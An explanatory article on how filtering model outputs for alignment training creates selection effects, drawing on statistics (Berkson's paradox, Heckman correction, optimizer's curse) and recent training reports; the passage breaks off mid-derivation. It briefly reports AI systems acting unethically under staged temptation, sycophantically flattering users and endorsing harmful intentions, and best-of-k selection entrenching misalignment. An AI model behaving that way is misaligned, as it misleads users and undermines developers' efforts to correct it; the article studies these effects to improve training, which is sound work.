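# Selection effects when alignment training data are filtered on the behavior being trained

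## Where filtering enters alignment training

Alignment training is the stage of development in which developers teach a language model how to behave, for example to refuse certain requests or to correct a user who is wrong. It requires a very large number of examples, and writing them all by hand is slow and expensive. Developers therefore have a model generate many outputs and apply a filter, a rule that decides which of these enter the training set. The rule usually depends on the behavior they want to teach. For example, a developer training for honesty keeps the honest answers. The kept examples then differ from the discarded ones in honesty, as intended, but they may also be shorter or come from easier questions. A selection effect is a difference between the kept and the original data that the filter causes and that a model can learn.

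*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes fine-tuning a model on about 10,000 transcripts, filtered to keep only those in which the assistant resisted a staged temptation to act unethically. On very similar test scenarios, misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Selection is one possible reason the gain was so small, though not the only one.

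### The training methods

A language model begins as a predictor of text. Given "The quick brown fox", it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Supervised fine-tuning continues the same exercise on a smaller and better set of example responses. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses the question of how many legs a spider has, followed by the answer. Training adjusts the model to minimize

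loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is token number t of the answer, sₜ is all the text before it, and π is the probability the model assigns. Nothing in the formula records why a developer chose the example. The tokens that make an answer polite or long-winded count exactly as much as the ones that make it correct.

Because good answers are scarce, developers use the model itself to generate them. In rejection sampling, they sample several responses to each prompt, keep those that pass a test and fine-tune the model on them. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew four responses to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, checked the final answers with a program, trained on the correct responses and repeated the cycle. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%. Best-of-k is the variant that keeps only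 the highest-scoring of k responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which four responses to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first is kept.

For many requests no test of correctness exists. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is wrong, yet a reader can say which is better, and that verdict turns the two into a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. A reward model, trained on many such pairs, gives any single response a score R. Its training rests on the assumption that the probability of preferring response w to response l depends only on the gap between their scores:

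P(w over l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(w) − R(l))))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives w an 88% chance. Developers can also skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline.

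Because human readers are slow, developers often replace them with a judge, a language model that grades or compares responses. For the Japanese model family in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers kept a generated sample only if it scored the maximum of 5 on all five grading dimensions.

In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly answers a prompt, receives a reward and changes slightly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full public account of such training. For mathematics, a program returns a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not, and the algorithm then subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight answers are right, each right one counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong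 ones less likely. Bad responses therefore still provide information for training, whereas rejection sampling discards them.

Filtering continues at this stage. If all attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every attempt's score equals the group average, and the *Olmo 3* team removes the whole group. Xiong and colleagues studied GRPO, the algorithm that Olmo 3's method builds on, and found that most of its advantage over the simplest form of reinforcement learning comes from implicitly discarding prompts with no correct response.

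### Three points at which a filter acts

A filter can change which prompts survive, which response stays for a given prompt, and which preference pairs stay.

Filtering responses often removes prompts unintentionally, because a prompt with no passing response produces no training example. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model that reorders lists of items answered each of 6,000 prompts eight times, and a response passed if it put the known correct item first. Only 1,912 prompts, or 31.87%, produced a training example. If a prompt's acceptance rate, a, is the share of its outputs that pass the filter, the prompt survives eight independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − a)⁸. That probability is above 99% when a is one half and about 34% when a is one in twenty, so a filter that tests answers also favors easy prompts.

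How the developer ranks responses matters too. Lambert works through a case with five prompts and four responses each, from which the developer wants five training examples. Choosing the best response to each prompt keeps every prompt. Choosing the five best responses overall does not:

| Prompt | Scores of its four responses | Best per prompt | Five best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
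| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

For each prompt that survives filtering, a project must also choose which passing responses to keep. The item-ranking project kept the first one generated, which adds no further preference among them. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a weather-reporting agent, keeps at most two fully correct runs per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. The kept runs therefore tend to be shorter and have fewer errors than the average correct run. A large model earned full credit on 55.0% of its runs and a small one on 31.7%, so the same rule discards much more of the small model's output.

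A preference pair also needs both a winner and a loser. In *Q-Reflector* (2026), a model compared screenshots from before and after an action on a computer and judged whether the action had worked. The developers sampled five responses per input and paired right verdicts with wrong ones. This produced 559 pairs from 880 inputs, so at least 321 inputs contributed nothing. If *a* is the acceptance rate, the chance that five samples include both right and wrong verdicts is 1 − a⁵ − (1 − a)⁵, which is 94% when *a* is 50% but only 23% when it is 5% or 95%. Pairing therefore favors prompts of middling difficulty, whereas rejection sampling favors easy ones.

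### What a filter depends on

Some filters use only information that is fixed before the model answers. *Olmo 3* dropped material with unclear licenses and thinned out topics such as requests for images, which a text model cannot fulfill. Such filters change the mix of questions but keep the model's full range of answers to each remaining question.

Filters on the text used in early training can still cause harm. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that English-centered filtering can shift the distribution of topics, and that toxicity filters may remove a disproportionate amount of dialect. But a developer can usually see such shifts by counting topics and sources.

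Other filters depend on the answer. The same *Olmo 3* pipeline removed responses that failed test cases, stopped mid-reasoning or repeated themselves too much. Filters that remove prompts can also depend on answers. Before one reinforcement learning run, the team had the model try each problem eight times and removed problems that it solved more than 62.5% of the time, so a different starting model would have left a different set of problems.

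Four features that depend on the answer recur as filters in alignment work. The simplest is the behavior label, as with the Anthropic transcripts, which were kept if the assistant behaved well.

The second is the size of a change. Developers keep cases in which two responses, or two measurements, differ widely. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) concerns a model that describes another model's internal states in words. For each input, its developers sampled eight descriptions, paired the highest-scoring eligible one with the lowest-scoring one, and kept the pair only if the scores differed by more than 0.2. The *Olmo 3* team also sought large contrasts by making the worst available response the rejected one, which raised the average benchmark score from 56.3 to 57.4. However, a large measured gap is partly due to chance, so gaps selected for their size are subject to regression to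 the mean.

The third place filtering enters is agreement among judges. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to stop siding with whoever asks for advice. For each personal conflict, a frozen copy of the model simulated the people affected, including the user, and each could veto a response. A response that all of them accepted became the preferred half of a pair, and one that drew a veto became the rejected half. The trained model endorsed stated intentions to cause harm 3.4% of the time, down from 34.4%. But one model simulated all of these people, so their unanimity is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent readers would be.

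The last feature is confidence, measured by the probability the model assigns to its own answer or by how often its repeated attempts agree. Developers can select for high or low confidence. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on models for robots and other embodied systems, favors questions on which the model is uncertain. It trains on questions the model answers correctly only some of the time, plus a controlled share of easy ones, and excludes those the model never gets right.

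### Why developers filter

Filtering takes little skilled human time, the resource developers have least of. As Patel notes, a person can pick the best of several responses far more easily than write a good one, and a reward model or a test program can do the picking instead. But filtering takes a lot of computing, since ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts means a million generations.

Filters also remove plain errors. *CRAFT* (2026), on an agent that writes code to answer data questions, describes three successive filters. The first removes code that does not run, the second removes empty or incomplete results, and the third uses a panel of language-model judges to check for mismatches between the request, plan and code. Of more than 100,000 generations, 15,100 passed all three.

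Filtering often raises scores. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) report in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that dropping failed runs improved a coding agent's solve rate by 2.4% on a benchmark of real software problems. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.8% when its training pipeline included a rejection-sampling stage and 37.1% when it didn't. The same stage added 0.8 points for a 27-billion-parameter model that already scored 79%.

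Filtering for quality does not always improve a model. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on the 57.1% of samples above a quality threshold failed to improve on the starting model on several benchmarks. *Olmo 3* reports that fine-tuning directly on responses from a strong outside model lowered its own model's average from 70.3 to 64.5. When the same responses were used as the preferred halves of pairs, against responses from a much weaker model, the average rose to 72.9. An example's quality evidently does not fully determine what a model gains from it. Filtering can also discard useful data. Slinko and colleagues observe that failed runs make up a large part of the data on hard tasks and may be partly right. When they kept those runs and excluded only the faulty steps from the training loss, the improvement grew from 2.4% to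 3.7%.

### What else the kept examples share

A benchmark score measures the property the developer wanted, or something close to it, but doesn't show what else the kept examples have in common.

Length is a familiar example of a trait that filtering can select for unintentionally. Patel warns that if a scorer gives wordy answers higher scores, repeated selection can produce a model that always gives long answers. The *Olmo 3* team found that in a fifth of the judge-labeled pairs in its preference data, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team then kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The team could do this because it knew to check length, which is easy to count.

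Other shared traits are harder to spot. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users at the expense of accuracy more than twice as often after preference training. The rate rose less with pairs labeled by a judge than with pairs that simply set a large model's response against a small model's. So the way developers build pairs affects a trait they are not selecting for. The comparison does not isolate filtering, because the two sets of pairs also came from different models. Statistics gives a more general reason to expect such side effects. Selecting on a collider, a variable with several causes, makes those causes correlated among the selected cases.

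The evidence comes from theory, controlled experiments, data audits and training records. Theory can show what a filter must do to a data set under stated assumptions, but not how large the effect is in a real model. If the comparison data are suitable, a controlled experiment can show that the filter caused a change in the trained model. Lambert suggests matching every run on reward-selected responses with a run on randomly selected ones. Suitable data can be hard to find. For *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, the developers built their comparison set from tasks that a judge had rejected. One source had only 1,429 of the 2,086 rejected tasks they needed, so they added 657 accepted ones. The measured difference therefore understates the effect of selection.

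A data audit compares kept and discarded examples. It can reveal differences that a model could learn, but not whether any model learned them. Its findings are also only as reliable as its measurements. Frauen and colleagues note that if a judge favors long responses and no unbiased labels exist, judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise. Training records can show what happened in a full-scale pipeline, but developers changed many things at once and rarely assigned any of them at random.

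## What statistics says about selecting on an outcome

Medical researchers and economists dealt with filtered data decades before language models. Hospital data include only people who were ill enough to go there, and surveys record wages only for people with jobs. In both cases, who enters the data depends on the outcome being studied, just as a filter for honest answers depends on honesty. This kind of selection can create false correlations, weaken real ones and exaggerate measured differences, though under some conditions it does no harm.

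### Berkson's paradox and colliders

Suppose a model generates 100 answers to a question. Half are polite, half are brief, and the two traits are independent, so each of the four combinations occurs 25 times. An "either-trait" filter keeps every answer that is polite, brief or both. A "graded" filter keeps an answer with probability 20% if it has neither trait, 40% if it has one and 80% if it has both.

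| Answer | Generated | Kept by the either-trait filter | Kept by the graded filter (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and brief | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Polite only | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Brief only | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 45 |

Under the either-trait filter, 50 of the 75 kept answers are polite and 50 are brief, so the frequency of each trait has risen from one half to two thirds. But the traits are no longer independent. Every impolite answer that was kept is brief, while only half of the polite ones are. The filter has changed the correlation between the traits from zero to −0.5, although nothing in the way the model writes connects them. A model trained on these 75 answers could learn that impolite answers are always brief.

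Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). In his hypothetical case, as Kraus (1954) describes it in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association...*, a researcher wants to know whether gallbladder disease causes or worsens diabetes. The researcher counts cases of gallbladder disease among a hospital's diabetics and, for comparison, among its patients with defective eyesight. This comparison can mislead because someone with two conditions has two chances of being hospitalized.

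An invented example illustrates the size of the problem. Suppose gallbladder disease affects 10% of diabetics and 10% of people with defective eyesight. Gallbladder disease hospitalizes 30% of the people who have it, diabetes 10%, and defective eyesight 20%. Of 1,000 diabetics, 100 also have gallbladder disease, and 37 of those enter the hospital, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. Of the other 900, 90 enter the hospital. Gallbladder disease therefore affects 37 of 127 hospitalized diabetics, or 29%. The same calculation for the eye patients gives 44 of 224, or 20%. The hospital's records would show an apparent link between diabetes and gallbladder disease that does not exist in the population.

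Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, traced many biases in epidemiology to the same structure, including those from volunteering, dropout and missing answers. In each, the researcher looks only at cases with a particular value of a collider, a variable with two causes. One is the exposure under study or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. In their example, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are unrelated in the population. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke than those with it, because something else must have made them ill. If the disease had no other causes, any heart patient without one cause would have the other, as with the rude answers above.

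Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, later gave a more general definition of selection bias, based on the outcomes people would have with and without the exposure. Any bias under the collider account is also a bias under this definition.

Several points in the 2004 paper also apply to filters. Selecting on a consequence of the collider has a similar effect: the gene variant and smoking are also correlated among people who take a diuretic because of their heart disease. So a filter on users' approval can create a correlation between the traits that make an answer good, even though nobody measured goodness directly. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the selection comes afterwards. A randomized drug trial is still biased if side effects and severe illness both cause patients to drop out. A larger sample doesn't help either, because these correlations,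 unlike chance ones, don't shrink as data accumulate. A developer who generates ten times as many answers and applies the same filter gets the same distortion with less random variation.

Selecting on two traits does not always make them correlated. Of the 45 answers the graded filter keeps, 30 are polite, again two thirds. Two thirds of the polite answers are brief (20 of 30), and so are two thirds of the impolite ones (10 of 15). The traits stay independent because each doubles an answer's chance of being kept, whether or not the other is present. Both filters raise the frequency of each trait by the same amount, so an audit that counts one trait at a time would give the same result for both. Other filters create a positive correlation. If a developer keeps only the answers on which two judges agree, the judges' verdicts always match in the kept data, however unreliable each judge is.

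Kraus thought that warnings like Berkson's had made some researchers too suspicious of hospital data, which then provided much of the evidence against cigarettes. He imagined a population of a million in which smoking and lung cancer are unrelated and 60% of people smoke. Hospitals admit half of the lung cancer patients but only 0.5% of everyone else, a hundredfold difference. Yet 300 of the 500 hospitalized cancer patients smoke, as do 2,997 of the 4,995 controls, exactly 60% of each group. Smoking does not itself put anyone in the hospital, so admission depends only on the disease. In Berkson's case, the trait under study is an illness that can itself put people in the hospital. Whether the second trait directly affects acceptance therefore matters more than how strict the filter is.

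Selection can also hide a real association. In another of Kraus's imagined populations, 80% of lung cancer patients smoke, compared with 60% of other people. But the researcher unknowingly picks hospital controls with diseases that are also more common in smokers, so 80.8% of the controls smoke and the link to lung cancer disappears.

Attempts to repair a data set can also select on a collider. The *Olmo 3* team, for instance, limited the difference in length between the two responses in some preference pairs. Length is a collider because both useful detail and padding make a response longer. Between two responses of equal length, the one with more detail must have less padding. That correlation is probably welcome, but similar ones can bias a study's results. Hernán and colleagues describe HIV studies in which doctors use a patient's immune-cell count to decide on later treatment, so researchers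 need to adjust for the count. But earlier treatment also raises the count. Among patients with equally low counts, those already on treatment are likely to be sicker, so comparing patients with the same count makes the earlier treatment look worse than it is.

### Truncation on the dependent variable

A filter can also distort a real relationship. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992), a review of methods used in social science, gives the example of estimating the effect of education on income using only people who earn less than $15,000. The example is realistic because in the 1970s the US government ran income support experiments that enrolled only poorer families, and researchers later used the control groups to study other questions.

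The following made-up incomes, in thousands of dollars, show what happens. Each level of education has three people.

| Education | All incomes | Average | Incomes below 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4, 8, 12 | 8 | 4, 8, 12 | 8 |
| Medium | 8, 12, 16 | 12 | 8, 12 | 10 |
| High | 12, 16, 20 | 16 | 12 | 12 |

In the full group, each step up in education adds $4,000 to income. A line fitted to the six people below the ceiling rises by only $2,000 a step. The ceiling removes people whose incomes are high for their education, and it removes more of them at higher levels of education. The one highly educated person left in the sample is there because something other than education holds their income down.

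The regression model is Y = Xβ + ε, where Y is income, X is education, β is the effect of education on income, and ε is everything else that influences income. Ordinary regression estimates β correctly only if ε is unrelated to X. In the truncated sample, the average of ε is 0 at the low level of education, −2 at the medium level and −4 at the high level, so the regression underestimates β. The same bias arises when a high income merely makes inclusion less likely. Winship and Mare warn that with several explanatory variables, the bias can go in either direction.

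Studies of students within individual colleges had found that scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, predict graduation poorly. But those students had already applied, gained admission and chosen to attend, and each step depended on characteristics the researchers could not see. In 1983, Manski and Wise modeled those steps together with graduation and found that SAT scores were a strong predictor.

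Something similar happens when a developer keeps only answers that score above a cutoff. Hard questions get worse answers on average, but the filter removes every answer below the cutoff. The remaining data therefore understate how much difficulty lowers quality, and a model trained on them learns from hard questions answered nearly as well as easy ones.

The economist James Heckman published the best-known correction in 1979. It adds a second equation for inclusion: the data contain Y only when Zα + v is above zero. Z stands for the measured variables that affect inclusion, α for their effects and v for the unmeasured influences, scaled to have a variance of 1. Among the included cases, the average outcome is then

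E[Y | included] = Xβ + σ · λ(Zα), where λ(t) = φ(t) / Φ(t)

Here σ is the covariance between ε and v, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of t, which equals the probability of inclusion. The ratio λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the average of v among included cases. It is 0.20 when 90% of similar cases are included, 0.80 when half are and 1.755 when only a tenth are, so unmeasured influences play a larger part among included cases when inclusion is rarer. An ordinary regression leaves out the term σ · λ and attributes its effect to the measured variables that vary with it. If σ is zero, the unmeasured influences on inclusion are unrelated to the outcome, and no correction is needed.

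To apply the method, a researcher first estimates the inclusion equation from included and excluded cases together, then computes λ for each included case and adds it to the regression as an extra variable. The first step requires Z for the excluded cases, so a developer would need to save the discarded outputs.

The correction also assumes that v is normally distributed with the same variance for every case, and that the mean of ε is linear in v. In practice, it needs at least one variable that affects inclusion but not the outcome. Without one, only the curvature of λ separates selection from the ordinary effects of X, and there is seldom good reason to trust the exact shape of that curve.

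These assumptions matter most when a filter is strict. Winship and Mare cite an analysis of a simpler, related model in which wrongly assuming a normal distribution did little harm if 75% of the sample was complete, but caused substantial bias in almost all cases if less than 50% was. Alignment filters often keep much less than half of the data. The *CRAFT* project, for example, kept about 15% of its generations. Methods closely related to Heckman's also had mixed results when tested against randomized trials of job-training programs. Their estimates were closer to the experimental results than those from ordinary regression, but they often missed by a wide margin and changed with the choice of variables in the inclusion equation.

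### Regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse

Most filters act on a measurement, such as a judge's score or the difference between two scores, and measurements contain noise. Suppose the true effect and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The measured value is their sum, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so if a developer keeps the top tenth of cases by measured value, their measured values average 1.755 × √2 ≈ 2.48.

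The true effect in the kept cases averages 1.24, half the measured average, because the effect and the noise vary equally and each accounts on average for half of any measured value. A second measurement with fresh noise would also average 1.24. The average would fall without any change in the cases, because the favorable noise that helped get them selected would not repeat.

In general, the real share of the measured value is the variance of the true effect divided by the total variance. Changing the amount of noise has a counterintuitive result:

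| Variance of the noise | Average measured value in the top tenth | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.755 | 1.755 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 3.51 | 0.88 |

When cases are selected for high scores, a noisier measurement raises the selected cases' scores and lowers their average true value. So if a developer collects conversations in which a model's stated belief moved a long way, the large average movement is poor evidence that the conversations were persuasive. Measuring the selected cases again is an easy check, but it removes only errors that vary from one measurement to the next. A judge that consistently overrates a confident tone will overrate the same answers the second time, and detecting that error requires a different kind of measurement.

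Choosing the best of several options has the same problem. Smith and Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on business decisions. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post by the blogger lukeprog, explains it with an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. Several options all have a true value of 0, and the error in each estimate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one is probably highest because of a favorable error. With three options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average (exactly 3 / (2√π)), and with thirty, by about 2. Best-of-k sampling makes the same kind of choice, using scores from a judge or reward model as the estimates.

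The textbook case is extreme because no option is better than another. A commenter on the post pointed out that the curse matters less when the true values differ more. If true quality also has a variance of 1, the best-scoring of three responses has an average score of 1.20, of which 0.60 is true quality. Choosing by a noisy score then improves the data, but the real gain is about half the gain in scores.

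Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. This moves high estimates down toward the prior, and moves noisier ones further. It can change the choice when some options' estimates are noisier than others. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* described ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these reads 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the accurately labeled one.

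But if one judge scores every response with the same amount of noise, and every response has the same prior, the remedy lowers the scores without changing their order. Best-of-k then keeps the same response, and the developer gains only a more realistic estimate of how good it is. The remedy also needs a sensible prior, and other readers of the post doubted that one is always available.

### When selection does no harm

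All of these cases fit one identity from probability theory. For an input x and an output y,

p(y | x, kept) = p(y | x) × P(kept | x, y) / P(kept | x)

For a given input, the filter multiplies the probability of each output by the fraction on the right. If the chance of being kept depends on x alone, the fraction equals 1 and the outputs for that input keep their original distribution. In the income example, dropping everyone with a high level of education leaves average incomes of $8,000 and $12,000 at the other two levels, so the slope is still $4,000. Winship and Mare add that the model must be correctly specified for this to hold. If income rose much faster at the top, a straight line fitted to the lower levels would miss the steeper rise.

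For a language model, x is the prompt, so removing prompts by topic, as *Olmo 3* did, meets this condition. But the prompt must contain all the information the filter uses. If a developer filters conversations by the user's age, and age affects the answers but does not appear in the prompt, the filter is selecting on a variable hidden from the model.

Frauen and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems that send each question to one of several models. If harder questions go to the larger model, it can look worse in the raw logs. Comparing the models on similar questions fixes this if the logs contain everything that influenced both the routing and the result. According to the paper, it is an open question whether they do.

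Selection that depends on the output is also harmless if the researcher knows each case's probability of inclusion, p, and can correct for it by counting each included case 1/p times. This is called inverse-probability weighting. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, four untreated women in an HIV study are similar in age and immune-cell count, and three drop out. The fourth had an estimated one-in-four chance of staying, so she counts four times, representing herself and the three who left. The same method undoes the graded filter from the start of this section. Answers with both traits get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, those with one trait 2.5, and those with neither 5. The groups of 20, 10, 10 and 5 kept answers then each count as 25, their original size.

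The method works for the women only if the one who stayed resembles those who left. The estimated probability must account for every factor that independently affects both staying and the outcome, and no test on the data can confirm that it does. Developers are better placed here because they wrote the filter and can keep the data it rejected.

But weighting fails when some cases have no chance of inclusion, which is true of most filters because a fixed rule accepts a given output with probability 1 or 0. Under the either-trait filter, all 75 kept answers have a weight of 1, so the weighted data are still two-thirds polite. The 25 answers with neither trait would need a weight of 1/0, and none of them remain in the data. Very small probabilities are nearly as bad. If one kind of answer passes once in a thousand attempts on average, 1,000 attempts leave no example 37% of the time. When only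 one gets through, it has a weight of 1,000 and must represent a thousand different answers.

Developers can avoid this by keeping a small random share of the outputs that fail. If they keep 5%, each one counts 20 times in any calculation that needs the original distribution. They can also use each prompt's acceptance rate to compute weights that correct the mix of prompts, as long as every prompt has some passing answers.

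Without such a sample, an analyst can still set limits on what the filter removed. Someone who sees only the 75 answers kept by the either-trait filter, and knows that 25 are missing, can work out that between 50 and 75 of the original 100 were polite. Winship and Mare credit this approach to Manski. Frauen and colleagues call it partial identification and suggest using it for preference data in which some responses were more likely than others to reach labelers.

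### What a trainer wants instead

These corrections are designed to recover the original distribution, which a developer training for honesty does not want because it includes the dishonest answers. Weighting that perfectly reversed the filter would remove the intended change as well as the unintended ones. A statistician would call both kinds of change bias, but only the unintended ones are a problem for the developer.

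Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them honest, and that 30 of the honest answers and 20 of the dishonest ones are brief. Keeping only the honest answers raises the share of brief ones from 50% to 60%. This happens because brevity and honesty were already correlated before filtering, not because of a collider. If the developer wants more honesty but the same mix of lengths, weighting each brief honest answer by 25/30 and each longer one by 25/20 makes the data entirely honest and half brief. This works because the honest answers include both lengths and the developer measured length, so shifts in unmeasured traits remain.

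Developers also cannot use statistics to decide which shifts are unintended. Explaining to users why they are wrong usually takes more words than agreeing with them, so a filter against sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) would tend to keep longer answers. Reweighting the kept answers to restore the original mix of lengths would favor corrections that leave out the reasons. Whether the extra length is a side effect or part of a good correction depends on how the developer wants the model to answer.

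## What training on filtered model outputs optimises

What a filtered data set teaches depends on which prompts and responses pass the filter, and how often.

### The distribution of kept examples

Suppose prompt x occurs with frequency p(x), the model gives response y with probability p(y | x), and the filter accepts that response with probability a(x, y). This probability is 1 or 0 for a fixed rule, but can lie in between for a judge whose verdicts vary from one reading to the next. Averaging over the model's responses gives the prompt's acceptance rate:

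A(x) = Σᵧ p(y | x) · a(x, y)

The chance that a prompt and a response enter the training set together is proportional to p(x) · p(y | x) · a(x, y), which splits into two factors:

[p(x) · A(x)] × [p(y | x) · a(x, y) / A(x)]

The first factor is, up to a constant, the mix of prompts in the kept data. The second is the distribution of kept responses to a given prompt, by the identity from the previous section, written here in new notation.

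Suppose a prompt set contains equal numbers of easy prompts, with an acceptance rate of 90%, and hard prompts, with a rate of 10%. If the model answers each prompt once, the kept data contain nine easy prompts for every hard one. With eight attempts per prompt and at most one kept response, nearly all the easy prompts and 57% of the hard ones remain in the data, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. A developer who samples until every prompt has a passing response gets equal numbers, but needs an average of ten attempts per hard prompt and 1.1 per easy one.

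The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model's responses to each prompt have the same distribution as the kept responses. If the filter applies a fixed rule, a model that imitated the kept responses perfectly would stop giving responses that fail the filter and would give the rest in the same relative proportions as before. The mix of prompts would not affect such a model, because it would learn the responses to each prompt separately.

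A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the mix of easy and hard prompts in the filtered data affects what it learns. Suppose the data start out evenly split between easy and hard prompts, 80% of the answers to easy prompts and 20% of the answers to hard ones are short, and the filter does not select on length. Filtering leaves the share of short answers within each group unchanged, but if 90% of the kept examples are easy, the share across the whole data set rises from 50% to 74%. A perfect imitator would learn nothing new about length from this shift, but a real model might start giving short answers to hard questions.

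### Compounding over several rounds

The same formula applies to a trait that nobody measures, such as a flattering opening sentence. Suppose outputs with the trait pass 1.2 times as often as outputs without it. Filtering then multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.2. If 10% of outputs had the trait, the odds go from 1:9 to 1.2:9, and the share rises to 11.8%. A developer who inspected 500 kept examples could not reliably detect such a small change. But the odds grow by another factor of 1.2 each time the developer retrains the model on the kept data, samples from it and filters again.

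| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Trait that starts at 10% | Trait that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 81% | 28% |

The table assumes that the model imitates its training data perfectly and that the ratio stays at 1.2, but these assumptions conflict under a fixed rule. Suppose 60% of outputs with the trait pass and 50% of those without it. After one round, a perfect imitator produces only outputs that pass. The second round therefore rejects nothing, so the ratio drops to 1 and the trait stays at 11.8% from then on.

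The effect compounds only if the filter keeps rejecting some outputs. This happens if the judge's verdicts are noisy, each round uses new prompts, or the model imitates imperfectly and still produces some failures. Real training usually meets at least one of these conditions, but the ratio may not hold steady as the model changes.

### When best-of-k amplifies misalignment

Best-of-k sampling keeps the highest-scoring of k responses, so a response's chance of acceptance depends on its competitors. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, analyze how this affects unwanted behavior for a single prompt with k independent responses and ties broken at random. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is misaligned, meaning that it shows the fault under study. They prove that if η never falls as the score rises, the kept response is at least as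 likely to be misaligned as a random one, and increasing k never lowers that probability. If η never rises with the score, both conclusions reverse.

The proof has three steps. First, the highest of k scores is below a value t only if all k are, so if a single score is below t with probability F(t), the highest is below t with probability F(t)ᵏ, which is at most F(t). Selection therefore shifts scores upward. Second, selection depends only on the scores, so a selected output with score s is misaligned with probability η(s). Third, if η never decreases as the score rises, its average over the selected scores is at least as large as its average over the original ones.

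Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(s) = 0.1 + 0.2s. A random response is then misaligned 20% of the time, the best of three 25% and the best of sixteen 28.8%. If instead η(s) = 0.3 − 0.2s, the best of three is misaligned 15% of the time and the best of sixteen 11.2%. The argument also applies to a filter that keeps every response above a cutoff, since this too shifts the scores of the kept responses upward.

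The proposition does not cover a curve that changes direction. A reward model might rank answers sensibly over most of its range but give its highest scores to flattery, so a small k could reduce sycophancy while a large k increased it. The proposition also requires the responses to come from the same distribution, so it does not apply to one of the methods that Africa and Mani test, where the three candidates come from three different decoding procedures. The result describes the kept responses before any training on them. In most of the paper's experiments η was nearly flat, so the proposition predicts little effect from selection among candidates.

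### Filtered fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

With a pass-or-fail reward, reinforcement learning tries to maximize the chance that a new response passes. If R(y) is 1 for a response that passes and 0 otherwise, that chance for a model π is

J(π) = E over y from π of [R(y)]

A developer who filters has only responses from an earlier model, μ. Weighting each one by how much more likely it is under π than under μ gives the same quantity:

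J(π) = E over y from μ of [(π(y) / μ(y)) · R(y)]

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, then use the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive number u. Putting the ratio π/μ in place of u gives

J(π) ≥ E over y from μ of [R(y) · log π(y)] + constant

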